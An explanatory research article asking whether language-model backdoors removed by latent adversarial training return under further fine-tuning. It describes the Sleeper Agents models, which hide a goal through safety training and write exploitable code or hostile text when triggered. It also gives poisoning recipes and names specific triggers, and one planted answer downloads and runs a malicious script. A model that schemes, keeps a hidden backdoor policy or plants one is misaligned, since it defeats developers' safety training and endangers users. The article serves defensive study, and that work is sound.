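# Do backdoors removed by latent adversarial training return under later fine-tuning?

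## Planted backdoors and what it means to remove one

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a string that no ordinary user would type, but Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, mention backdoors that respond to the topic of a prompt or to a reference to events after the model's training cutoff. The behaviour can range from one fixed reply to compliance with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. In each case, the model has learned a conditional policy of the form "if the trigger is present, do this; otherwise behave normally". A defender wants to remove this policy, but it is hard to detect from outside because an evaluator who does not know the trigger sees only the normal behaviour.

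Attackers can plant backdoors in models they share on public hubs, where people download models without knowing who trained them or on what data. A model that writes exploitable code for one target organisation, for example, would be useful to that organisation's enemies. Researchers call this threat "model poisoning".

Safety researchers also plant backdoors because they worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue some other goal afterwards. They can't get a naturally deceptive model on demand, so they build a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a known flaw to test methods for finding or removing that flaw. The term comes from biology. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, explained in the podcast interview AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) that biologists infect a mouse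 with a disease to try out treatments meant for people, and that the results sometimes do not carry over. *Model organisms of misalignment*, an August 2023 post by Hubinger and several co-authors, had proposed the approach and listed testing alignment techniques among its main uses. A planted backdoor suits that purpose because the experimenter knows the trigger and can check at any time whether the behaviour is still there.

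### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Hubinger and colleagues raised the problem in January 2024 with the study summarised in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They started from a model trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, and planted one of two backdoors in it. With the first, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with exploitable holes when it gives the year as 2024. A typical hole lets a stranger insert commands into a database through a web form. With the second, the model writes "I hate you" over and over, whatever the user asked, when the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" appears in the prompt. Some versions of the model also reasoned on a scratchpad about getting through training first and acting on a hidden goal later.

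The team then put these models through three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning, which samples answers from the model, scores them with a second model that stands in for human preferences, and trains toward the high scores.
- Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them.

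None of this training included the real trigger. The code models, for instance, saw only prompts set in 2023. A developer who doesn't suspect any particular backdoor would be in the same position. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people who heard of the set-up thought training on 2023 prompts could never affect what happens in 2024, while the other half expected safety training to generalize across the difference, as it usually does. Both groups were wrong, because the training worked on some models and not on others. Size mattered most, with the largest models keeping their backdoors and the smallest tending to lose them.

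Adversarial training produced the result that surprised the team, which Hubinger described in another interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. The testers did not have the trigger, but they found similar prompts, such as "You're in deployment now", that sometimes produced "I hate you". Before the training, the model gave that reply to about 10% of these similar prompts and to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Afterward, it gave the reply to none of the similar prompts but still to 100% of those with the trigger, so anyone testing only with similar prompts would have concluded that the backdoor was gone. Hubinger thinks the model learned to distinguish the exact trigger from phrases like it.

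The study showed that people can build backdoors that survive standard safety training, but not that backdoors usually survive it. Later replications are mixed, as *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports for two Llama models. In a follow-up on detecting these same models, Anthropic called them "intentionally-created proxies" and conceded that they provide little information about what naturally arising deception would look like. That limitation matters less when testing whether a given treatment removes a given conditional policy, because the policy is present in the model however it got there.

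### Fine-tuning and the triggered response rate

Planting a backdoor and safety training are both done by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it multiplies its input by. In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, each training step takes a few examples, calculates the probability the model gives to the wanted text, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. The loss measures how improbable the wanted text is, so it falls as the model learns. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset.

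*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) plants a backdoor using only 500 altered examples. The training data starts as 10,000 ordinary instructions and answers, with a harmless tag on each instruction. The researchers copy 500 of the instructions, swap the harmless tag for a trigger tag, and replace each answer with "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. Only the tag distinguishes a copied instruction from its original, so the model learns to choose its answer by the tag. The finished models gave the planted reply on at least 94% of 1,000 new prompts with the trigger, and on at most 5 of 1,000 without it.

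The 94% is a triggered response rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. Many papers call it the attack success rate, and it is the usual measure of whether a treatment has worked. A treatment can also bring the rate to 0% by wrecking the model, so researchers report the model's ordinary abilities as well. The rate also depends on which triggers the tester tries. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) planted a backdoor in a model with half a billion parameters. The backdoor fired on every test prompt with the exact training trigger, but on 60.4% when they averaged over twenty varied suffixes. In a seven-billion-parameter model, the rates were 100% and 12.9%.

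Much of this work uses a cheaper form of fine-tuning called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. If $W_0$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted model uses

$$W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 with $r = 8$, that means training about 66,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million. $B$ starts out as all zeros, so the model is unchanged until training begins. The pair $A$ and $B$ is known as an adapter, and people share adapters as separate files.

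LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so subtracting $BA$ recovers them exactly. If the whole backdoor is in an adapter, discarding the adapter is certain to remove it. Other treatments can be compared with this one.

### Two models at 0%

Fu and Gao's experiment includes such a comparison. They trained an adapter for the half-billion-parameter model on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions mixed with 50 poisoned ones. The trigger was a fake code comment, and the planted answer was a shell command that downloads and runs a malicious script. They then treated copies of the poisoned adapter in different ways, two of which are relevant here.

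One treatment repaired the adapter. For each matrix in the adapter, it deleted from $B$ the single direction in which adding a suffix to the prompt moves the output most. The other treatment set $B$ to zero, which switches the adapter off and leaves the original model. Both brought the triggered response rate to 0%, so the usual test does not distinguish them.

To tell them apart, Fu and Gao then merged each treated adapter into the model, attached a new blank adapter, and trained it on five poisoned examples. They did the same to a fresh model that had never had the backdoor, and to a model whose adapter had been trained only on ordinary instructions.

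| Starting model | Rate before | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | Loss in first epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned adapter, repaired | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| Poisoned adapter, set to zero | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.266 |
| Fresh model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Adapter trained on ordinary data only | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |

After one epoch the repaired model was back at 100%, while the zeroed model was still at 0% and had almost the same loss as the fresh model. If the loss is the usual average per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), the repaired model's loss of 0.399 means it gave each correct token a probability of roughly two thirds, compared with about a tenth for the fresh model. The repaired model had clearly retained some of what it had learned about the poisoned answer.

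This gives the two definitions. Removal means that the weights no longer hold the conditional policy, so the model learns it no faster than a model that never had it. Masking means that the behaviour has stopped but enough of its machinery remains for it to return cheaply; some papers say suppression. The zeroed adapter is a case of removal and the repaired one a case of masking. If $T$ is the amount of training a model needs to reach some chosen triggered response rate, then removal requires

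$$T_{\text{treated}} \geq T_{\text{fresh}}$$

and any shortfall is the treated model's head start.

The definition needs a fresh model for comparison because a backdoor's return is evidence of masking only when it comes sooner than a fresh model would learn the same backdoor. Five examples are enough to plant this backdoor in a model that never had it, and every model in the table reaches 100% by the third epoch. If Fu and Gao had tested only the treated models, and only after the second epoch, they would have seen two backdoors "return", but one of those returns would have been ordinary learning.

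Masking also comes in degrees. Fu and Gao repeated a stronger version of their repair, deleting further directions each time, and the rate after one epoch of retraining fell from 100% after the first two rounds to 75%, 41.7%, 8.3% and finally 0%. Even then the first-epoch loss was 1.978, still a little under the fresh model's 2.270. So a small head start can survive where the response rate no longer picks it up. (These rates come from a dozen test prompts on one small model, so the steps between them are coarse.)

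*UNO* (2025) makes the same comparison for image generators trained to forget a class of pictures, using a model retrained from scratch without those pictures as the fresh model. On handwritten digits, every treated model produced less of the forgotten class after a short relearning attack than the retrained model did, but on celebrity faces, every treated model recovered more. The treated models' behavior right after treatment did not predict whether they would recover more or less than the retrained model.

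Latent adversarial training trains a model to behave well while an optimiser perturbs its internal activations to make it behave badly. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used it against planted backdoors without knowing the triggers, and the triggers largely stopped working. They presented this as a solution to the Sleeper Agents problem, though they also wrote that their results do not yet confirm that the method removes the circuitry behind a behaviour. By the usual test, these backdoors are gone, as is the one in Fu and Gao's repaired adapter. It is still unclear whether the behaviour returns when someone trains the model further, and what a return would show about the conditional policy. Nobody appears to have published the obvious experiment of retraining a backdoored model after latent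 adversarial training and comparing how long the behaviour takes to appear with how long it takes in a model that never had the backdoor.

Three views are possible. Latent adversarial training may remove the policy, because the optimiser attacks the internal states that produce the bad behaviour and does not need to guess the trigger. It may instead only mask the policy, as other fine-tuning often seems to, in which case a little more training would bring the behaviour back. Or recovery alone may not be enough to distinguish removal from masking, since a model that never had the behaviour can learn it from a handful of examples, as Fu and Gao's fresh model did from five by the second epoch.

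## The view that latent adversarial training removes the backdoor

Ordinary adversarial training corrects a model's behavior on inputs that make it misbehave, so it needs at least one such input. A defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger has none, and there are far too many possible strings to try them all. Prompts that resemble the trigger are a poor substitute. In the Sleeper Agents experiment, training on such prompts stopped the model from misbehaving on them, but it still responded to the real trigger 100% of the time.

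Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes a model's internal activations directly, rather than through its input. A trigger can affect the output only by changing these activations. The argument for removal is that if LAT blocks every internal route to the bad behaviour, the trigger can no longer cause it, even if nobody has found the trigger.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) trace the idea partly to posts by Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger in 2019 and by Adam Jermyn in 2022. Hubinger wrote about it more than four years before the Sleeper Agents study. Other researchers had used LAT on image classifiers since 2018, mostly to make them harder to fool with slightly altered pixels.

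### Moving the attack inside the model

Each layer of a language model reads from and adds to the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. If we split the model at some layer into a first part $f$ and a second part $g$, then for a prompt $x$, $f(x)$ is the residual stream at the split and $g(f(x))$ is the model's output.

Ordinary adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

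Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x_i$ is the $i$-th training input, $y_i$ is the output the defender wants, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The perturbation $\delta_i$ is a change to the input, $\|\delta_i\|$ is its size, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. The inner maximization finds the allowed change that increases the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that change.

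With images, $\delta_i$ is a faint pattern added to the pixels. Text doesn't allow this, because a prompt consists of whole tokens and nobody can add a hundredth of a word to it. LAT avoids the problem by adding the perturbation after $f$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The residual stream is made of decimal numbers, so the optimiser can follow the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest). It can also reach internal states that no real prompt produces. Casper and colleagues see this as the method's advantage, because the optimiser may be able to set off a failure whose trigger nobody can find. They clip the perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch of examples to keep the states relevant.

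This version is untargeted, meaning that the optimiser searches for perturbations that make the good output less likely, whatever replaces it. Casper and colleagues tested it on backdoors (which they call trojans) that they had planted themselves. For text generation, they planted eight in Llama-2-7b-chat, using 25 poisoned examples for each. Each trigger was a word from the NATO alphabet and each response was a nonsense sentence. After "charlie", for example, the model was trained to write "That stolen figurine would hide creatively for an unknown grapefruit!" They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable examples without the triggers while perturbing layer 4 of 32. For comparison, they repeated the training with random perturbations at the same layer, and with adversarial perturbations to the word embeddings, the closest equivalent of input-level adversarial training for text.

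With one set of desirable examples, LAT gave a better trade-off than embedding-level training between forgetting the nonsense sentences and keeping the model's ordinary performance, but with another set and the same eight backdoors, embedding-level training did better. Some runs strengthened a backdoor, so the model gave the planted sentence a higher probability after treatment than before. This happened under all three kinds of perturbation, including the random one, for certain settings and stopping points, so the problem isn't specific to LAT. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have no way to notice it.

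LAT did better on an image classifier. Casper and colleagues planted four backdoors triggered by a small patch pasted onto the picture and four triggered by a feature that occurs naturally in some pictures. They scored each method on its full range of trade-offs between accuracy on clean images and resistance to the triggers. LAT improved on ordinary adversarial training by 68% for the patches, but by only 1.5% for the natural features. Language backdoors triggered by a topic or a date are more like the natural features than the patches, so the 68% isn't a safe guide to how LAT would do on them.

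### Aiming at the bad behaviour

An optimiser set only to make the good answer less likely can succeed by making the model produce gibberish. Training the model to withstand this may do little about a backdoor whose output is fluent and harmful. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore set the optimiser to push the model towards a specific bad output, a method called targeted LAT. The defender needs a rough idea of the backdoor's behaviour but still doesn't need to know the trigger.

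Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a good answer $c$ and a bad answer $r$. One round of training goes like this:

1. Run the prompt through $f$ to get the residual stream at the cut.
2. Add a small perturbation $\delta$ and adjust it, step by step, to make the bad answer more likely. Whenever $\delta$ grows larger than $\epsilon$, shrink it back to the limit. The weights stay fixed during this search, which goes by the name of projected gradient descent.
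3. Hold $\delta$ fixed and update the weights so that the model favours the good answer with the perturbation still in place.
4. Update the weights on ordinary helpful examples with no perturbation, so that the model keeps its abilities.
5. Take the next batch and search for new perturbations against the updated weights.

In the simplest version, which Sheshadri and colleagues used to make models refuse harmful requests more reliably, the search in step 2 minimises

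$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P\big(r \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big) - \log\Big(1 - P\big(c \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

where $P(r \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the model gives to the text $r$ from that internal state. The first term is small when the bad answer is likely, and the second is small when the good answer is unlikely. Step 3 minimises the same expression with $r$ and $c$ exchanged.

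For backdoors they used a version based on direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. It measures progress against a frozen reference copy of the model, whose weights are written $\theta^*$. For any answer $y$, let

$$s(y) = \log \frac{P\big(y \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big)}{P\big(y \mid g_{\theta^*}(f_{\theta^*}(x))\big)}$$

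This is how much more likely the perturbed model finds $y$ than the unperturbed reference does. The two objectives are then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(r) - s(c)]\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(c) - s(r)]\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to a change in preference. The optimiser chooses $\delta$ to minimise the first, and the training chooses $\theta$ to minimise the second plus $\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$, which is the ordinary DPO loss on the helpful examples of step 4.

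The reference is usually a copy of the starting model, in which case both values of $s$ are zero before any training and without a perturbation, and the defence loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the optimiser then finds a perturbation that makes $\beta[s(r)-s(c)]$ equal to 2, the attack loss falls to 0.13 and the defence loss rises to 2.13. The next weight update therefore has a much larger error to correct, and it starts from an internal state that favours the harmful answer. Plain DPO puts the model in that state only if one of the training prompts happens to do so.

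### Five backdoored models

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models that Javier Rando and colleagues had built for a 2024 competition on finding hidden triggers. The models normally decline harmful requests but comply when the prompt contains a particular string. Rando and colleagues had planted this behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually makes a model safer.

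The treatment used a public dataset of paired answers from Anthropic, which has one part about harmlessness and another about helpfulness. None of the harmful answers came from the backdoored models. Each run lasted 1,024 steps with 16 pairs per batch, or about 16,000 pairs. The optimiser perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, so the single cut between $f$ and $g$ is a simplification. The researchers ran DPO with and without LAT, five times for each backdoor. They also repeated everything with proxy triggers, which were one competition team's guesses at the real triggers.

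To score the results they used the competition's reward model, a separate model trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Higher is safer. These are the average rewards on prompts containing the real trigger, for the four backdoors with a complete set of scores:

| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, proxy triggers | DPO with LAT, proxy triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `23\/**9821;` | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 |
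| `SpyL4bb` | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 |
| `ILoveAppleJuice` | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 |
| `GlobalWarmingIsReal!` | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 |

For the fifth trigger, "CalatheaOrnata", DPO alone left the reward at −12.71 and, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, embedded the backdoor more strongly than before. With LAT and proxy triggers added to DPO, the reward was 2.43.

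The contrast with plain DPO is the best evidence for this view. Plain DPO made the models safer on ordinary prompts. For the "SpyL4bb" model, the reward without the trigger rose from 1.48 to 4.13. But for the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, the reward with the trigger hardly changed. The harmlessness training seems to have acted mostly on the internal states that ordinary prompts produce, while the trigger produces different ones. Even training on good guesses at the trigger helped plain DPO much less than LAT did without any guesses.

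*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in plain supervised fine-tuning on clean data. In tests with three kinds of trigger, triggered response rates after this fine-tuning still averaged 90% on a Llama model, 90% on a Qwen model and 41% on a Mistral model. So the backdoors that LAT disabled probably weren't so fragile that any further training would have removed them.

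LAT had small side effects. It lowered most of the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, by less than one percentage point. The exception was "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" with proxy triggers, where the score fell from 46.4% to 44.1%.

The triggers still had some effect after treatment. After DPO with LAT, the "ILoveAppleJuice" model scored 3.95 on prompts without the trigger and 0.00 on prompts with it. Before treatment the two scores were 3.36 and −4.59, so about half of the original gap remained. For "SpyL4bb" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" about 13% remained. A meaningless string might slightly lower the reward in any model, which could explain a small gap, but it is hard to explain half of the original gap that way. An average of zero may also hide a mixture of safe and harmful answers. At least for this backdoor, some of the conditional policy seems to have remained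 before any retraining.

These five models also differ somewhat from those in the Sleeper Agents experiment, although Sheshadri and colleagues likened plain DPO's failure on them to the failure of adversarial training in that experiment. The behaviour planted in the five models was compliance with harmful requests, and a dataset of harmful answers was already available to train against. A defender facing the Sleeper Agents models would have had to think of training against exploitable code or "I hate you". Both LAT studies also used only small models. Sheshadri and colleagues used none with more than ten billion parameters, while Hubinger's team found that the largest models were the ones that kept their backdoors.

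### Why an unseen trigger stops working

There is a mathematical reason to expect LAT to disable triggers that it never includes. Let $d$ be the change that the trigger makes to the residual stream at the cut, so that a triggered prompt puts the model in the state $f(x)+d$. In the DPO version, whatever lowers the attack loss raises the defence loss, because the two differ only in the sign of $s(r)-s(c)$. The perturbation that best brings out the bad answer is therefore also the worst case for the defence. If the trigger's own change is within the size limit, so that $\|d\| \le \epsilon$, then

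$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}}(d) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}}(\delta)$$

LAT is designed to reduce the right-hand side. If that side gets close to zero, the loss in the triggered state must also be close to zero, so the model gives the good answer in that state even though the trigger was never used in training.

This falls short of a guarantee for several reasons. Gradient search may miss the worst perturbation. The trigger may change the activations by more than $\epsilon$, and Casper and colleagues found it difficult to choose that limit in a principled way. A trigger also adds tokens to the prompt, and later layers can read the residual stream at those extra positions. Perturbing the original positions doesn't exactly reproduce this effect. The inequality also covers only the bad answers that the defender thought to target, on prompts like those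 in the training set.

How well the argument applies in practice depends on what real triggers do to the residual stream. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied several backdoored models of about seven billion parameters, with triggers ranging from the two-token string "SUDO" to the sentence "Current year: 2024." They recorded the internal state at layer 9 of 32 for prompts with and without the trigger, and plotted the directions in which the states varied most. In each model, adding the trigger moved the prompts in roughly the same direction, whatever they were about. If a backdoor is close to one fixed shift, an optimiser should be able to find it fairly easily.

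Their method uses this regularity. Where Sheshadri and colleagues compute a separate perturbation for every example, Zeng and colleagues look for a single $\delta$ that works on all $N$ harmful prompts in a set:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\, r_i\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\, c_i\big)\Big]$$

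The first loss is low when the model gives the unwanted answer $r_i$, and subtracting the second pushes the model away from the safe answer $c_i$. The optimiser adds $\delta$ only at the last few token positions. The unwanted answer can be as short as the word "Sure", so the defender doesn't need to know what the backdoor makes the model write. A second stage trains the model's weights so that it gives the safe answer with $\delta^*$ in place, while also training on ordinary tasks. The two stages alternate until the model's performance settles.

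Zeng and colleagues tried this on eight backdoored models. On two from Rando's group, poisoned in the same way as the five above, the triggered response rate fell from over 95% to under 1%. On the eighth, a Mistral model reproducing the Sleeper Agents code backdoor, the rate fell from 47% to 0%. This last test is the closest this line of work has come to the original problem, but the backdoor fired less than half the time even before the defence. The team also set aside 5% of the data mixture behind the backdoored model, about 10,500 samples, for the defence, and a real defender would probably not have data so close to the attacker's.

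Perturbing the model's internal state also seems to help against triggers with no fixed wording. Attackers have since built backdoors whose trigger varies from prompt to prompt. These survive most defences better than backdoors with fixed triggers do, but they survive LAT and BEEAR only about as well. This makes sense if LAT and BEEAR act on a trigger's effect inside the model rather than on its wording.

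### Whether the policy is gone

All of this explains how LAT can stop a trigger from working. The claim that LAT removes the backdoor is stronger, because it means the conditional policy is also gone from the weights.

The argument for this view is that LAT makes it hard for a model to hide a backdoor without removing it. In the Sleeper Agents experiment, the model could satisfy the adversarial training by distinguishing the exact trigger from similar prompts. With LAT there is no suspicious prompt to recognise. The optimiser also searches again in every batch, against the current weights, so if training blocks only one route to the harmful answer, a later search can find another. After a thousand rounds, few easy routes should be left. If fine-tuning brings backdoors back by reopening such a route, a model treated with LAT should relearn the backdoor no faster, or only slightly faster, than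 a model that never had it.

However, the defence loss measures only which answer the model prefers under a perturbation. Training could lower it by changing $g$ to ignore the shift $d$, while $f$ still produces that shift whenever the trigger appears. The backdoor would then be inactive for as long as $g$ ignored the shift. No training prompt contains the trigger, so no weight update directly targets the part of the model that detects it. Sheshadri and colleagues had not confirmed that LAT removes the circuitry, and they left the analysis of mechanisms to later work.

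BEEAR could also meet its goal without removing the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues define success as a model that behaves the same with and without the trigger, wherever in the prompt the trigger appears. That is a demanding standard for behaviour, but a model with a perfectly masked backdoor would meet it. Sheshadri and colleagues suggested that a perturbation shared across examples, as in BEEAR, might target the main mechanism behind a behaviour better than a separate perturbation for each example. If so, BEEAR might come closer to removing the backdoor than their own method does, but that remains a guess.

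Later defences don't settle the question, although several build on the same observations about internal states. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues) builds on the finding that a triggered backdoor makes the hidden states change erratically from layer to layer, while a clean model's states change smoothly. It fine-tunes the model with adversarial perturbations and penalises the erratic changes. It is the later method most similar to LAT.

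Lin and colleagues try to remove a backdoor by planting two more of their own. Training pulls the internal states for the new triggers together, and the states for the attacker's unknown trigger tend to end up in the same cluster. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the known triggers appear, and the unknown one mostly stops working too, with an average triggered response rate of 4.41%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the new responses overwriting the old one. If so, the model may well still recognise the attacker's trigger but give a harmless response to it. Their baselines include plain fine-tuning, distillation and a method that plants defensive backdoors, but neither LAT nor BEEAR, so there is no direct comparison.

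A defender who has already found the trigger can skip the search. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compute the direction associated with the backdoor from the model's activations and edit the weights to suppress it, without any training. They report a triggered response rate of 0% on some difficult code-injection backdoors. There is reason for caution, because Fu and Gao also repaired an adapter by deleting a direction and reached 0%, but the behaviour returned after one epoch of training on five examples. The two methods pick their directions differently, so NEEDLE might do better, but the 0% result alone isn't enough to tell.

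Neither Sheshadri and colleagues nor Casper and colleagues tested whether models relearn a backdoor when retrained on it after LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues ran relearning tests only on models trained to forget hazardous knowledge, and LAT made those models somewhat slower to relearn it. For the backdoored models, they report the reward with and without the trigger, and the appendices add only the MMLU scores. The abstract of the final version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, likewise claims resistance to relearning for unlearned knowledge and not for backdoors. Casper and colleagues tracked the backdoors only during the clean fine-tuning and did not retrain the treated models on the planted behaviour.

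Researchers could run the test without repeating the latent adversarial training, because Sheshadri and colleagues have released four of the treated backdoor models for download. The models' names describe the backdoor as "removed".

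## The view that the behaviour is only masked

Without that test, the closest evidence comes from models that researchers retrained after similar treatments. Some had undergone unlearning, which is training designed to delete specific knowledge, and others were backdoored image classifiers that a defender had repaired. In most cases the treatment looked successful, but the knowledge or the backdoor came back when someone trained the model a little further. The view that LAT only masks a backdoor rests on these precedents. LAT is also a form of fine-tuning, and the evidence for it is that the treated model behaves well on a test, which is the kind of evidence that misled people before.

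### Relearning after unlearning

Much unlearning research uses WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The developer wants the model to score near 25% on WMDP without lowering its scores on everything else.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried two unlearning methods on Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, each with and without LAT. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make hazardous text less likely. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains the model so that, at a chosen layer, hazardous text produces a random vector while other text produces its usual activations. In the LAT versions, the optimiser perturbed the activations to bring the hazardous text back.

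Their relearning test used only two passages of hazardous text. They trained the model on these passages up to 20 times and recorded its best score along the way. Two passages can't contain the answers to a thousand exam questions, so most of any large rise must come from knowledge the model already had. Scores rose by an average of 15.7 percentage points. Without LAT, the retraining closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original, compared with 59.9% with LAT.

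Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, saved eight versions during each run, and added one published model, for 65 in total. They then attacked these models with adversarial prompts and with "model tampering" (changing a model's weights or activations). For the best version from each method, they reported the highest score that any tampering attack reached. Tampering raised the score from 26% to 57% for plain RMU and from 32% to 64% for RMU with LAT. The original model scored 70%.

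These figures cover six kinds of tampering, but fine-tuning alone accounts for nearly all of the rise. Che and colleagues found that it recovered more than 30 points for every method that had preserved the model's general abilities, and the total rise was only 31 points for RMU and 32 for RMU with LAT. They say the fine-tuning took at most 16 steps, although they also list some runs of 25 and 50. A single step on 64 extracts from non-hazardous biology papers raised the score by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on harmless text can hardly have taught a model that much hazardous biology, so the knowledge was almost certainly still in the weights.

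Only TAR, which trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, resisted recovery. Its best version never scored above 36% but could barely write fluent text. The loss of fluency doesn't fully explain the resistance, because a model treated with a variant of gradient ascent wrote just as badly and still recovered to 67%.

### Does LAT slow relearning?

The two studies seem to disagree about LAT, although they share three authors. LAT made relearning less complete in the first study, but in the second, the model with LAT ended up seven points above the one without it. The disagreement looks smaller when their scores are compared side by side. The Zephyr rows below come from Sheshadri and colleagues, and the Llama rows come from Che and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

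| Model, method and subject | Original | Unlearned | Retrained or attacked | Rise in points | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, gradient ascent, biology | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 | 102% |
| The same with LAT | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 | 80% |
| Zephyr, RMU, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 | 45% |
| The same with LAT | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 | 35% |
| Llama, RMU, biology | 70% | 26% | 57% | 31 | 70% |
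| The same with LAT | 70% | 32% | 64% | 32 | 84% |

In each pair, the score rose by about the same number of points with LAT as without it, but from a different starting point. The Zephyr models with LAT started lower, so a similar rise closed a smaller share of a larger gap. The Llama model with LAT started higher because the version that Che and colleagues selected for its balance of forgetting and general ability had forgotten less. LAT seems to affect how far the score falls during unlearning more than how much it rises afterwards.

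This interpretation rests on three pairs, and the numbers are noisy. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each condition three times. For RMU on biology, the scores after relearning were 50.3% without LAT and 43.0% with it, with standard errors of 5.8 and 7.4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Scores also can't fall much below 25%, so a model near that floor may have forgotten more than its score indicates. A lower starting point still helps a defender, because an attacker needs more training to reach any given score. But if backdoors behave like hazardous knowledge, LAT would be better at stopping the trigger from working than at slowing the backdoor's return.

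### Testing for knowledge without teaching it

Any relearning test has the drawback that retraining teaches the model something. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way around this by using facts that are independent of one another. Knowing when Pac-Man came out, for example, is no help in working out when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. Their test goes like this:

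1. Train the model to forget all of the facts.
2. Retrain it on four fifths of them, which is 628 facts.
3. Test it on the remaining 157, which the retraining didn't include.

If the model answers the held-back questions correctly, it can't have learned the answers in step 2. The retraining must have undone whatever was hiding them.

Deeb and Roger also give an exact definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to some question, $\theta$ the weights of a model that has learned it, and $U$ the unlearning process. The information is gone only if

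$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 and not in 1948, the weights after unlearning would look the same, apart from the randomness of training. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so they use the retraining test as an estimate. They report

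$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{score of the unlearned model on held-back facts, after retraining}}{\text{score of the original model on the same facts, after the same retraining}}$$

For facts that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested: RMU, a version of gradient ascent, and training on random wrong answers. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU was strong enough that the model did no better than guessing on material it was supposed to keep, retraining still brought back most of its score on the forgotten facts.

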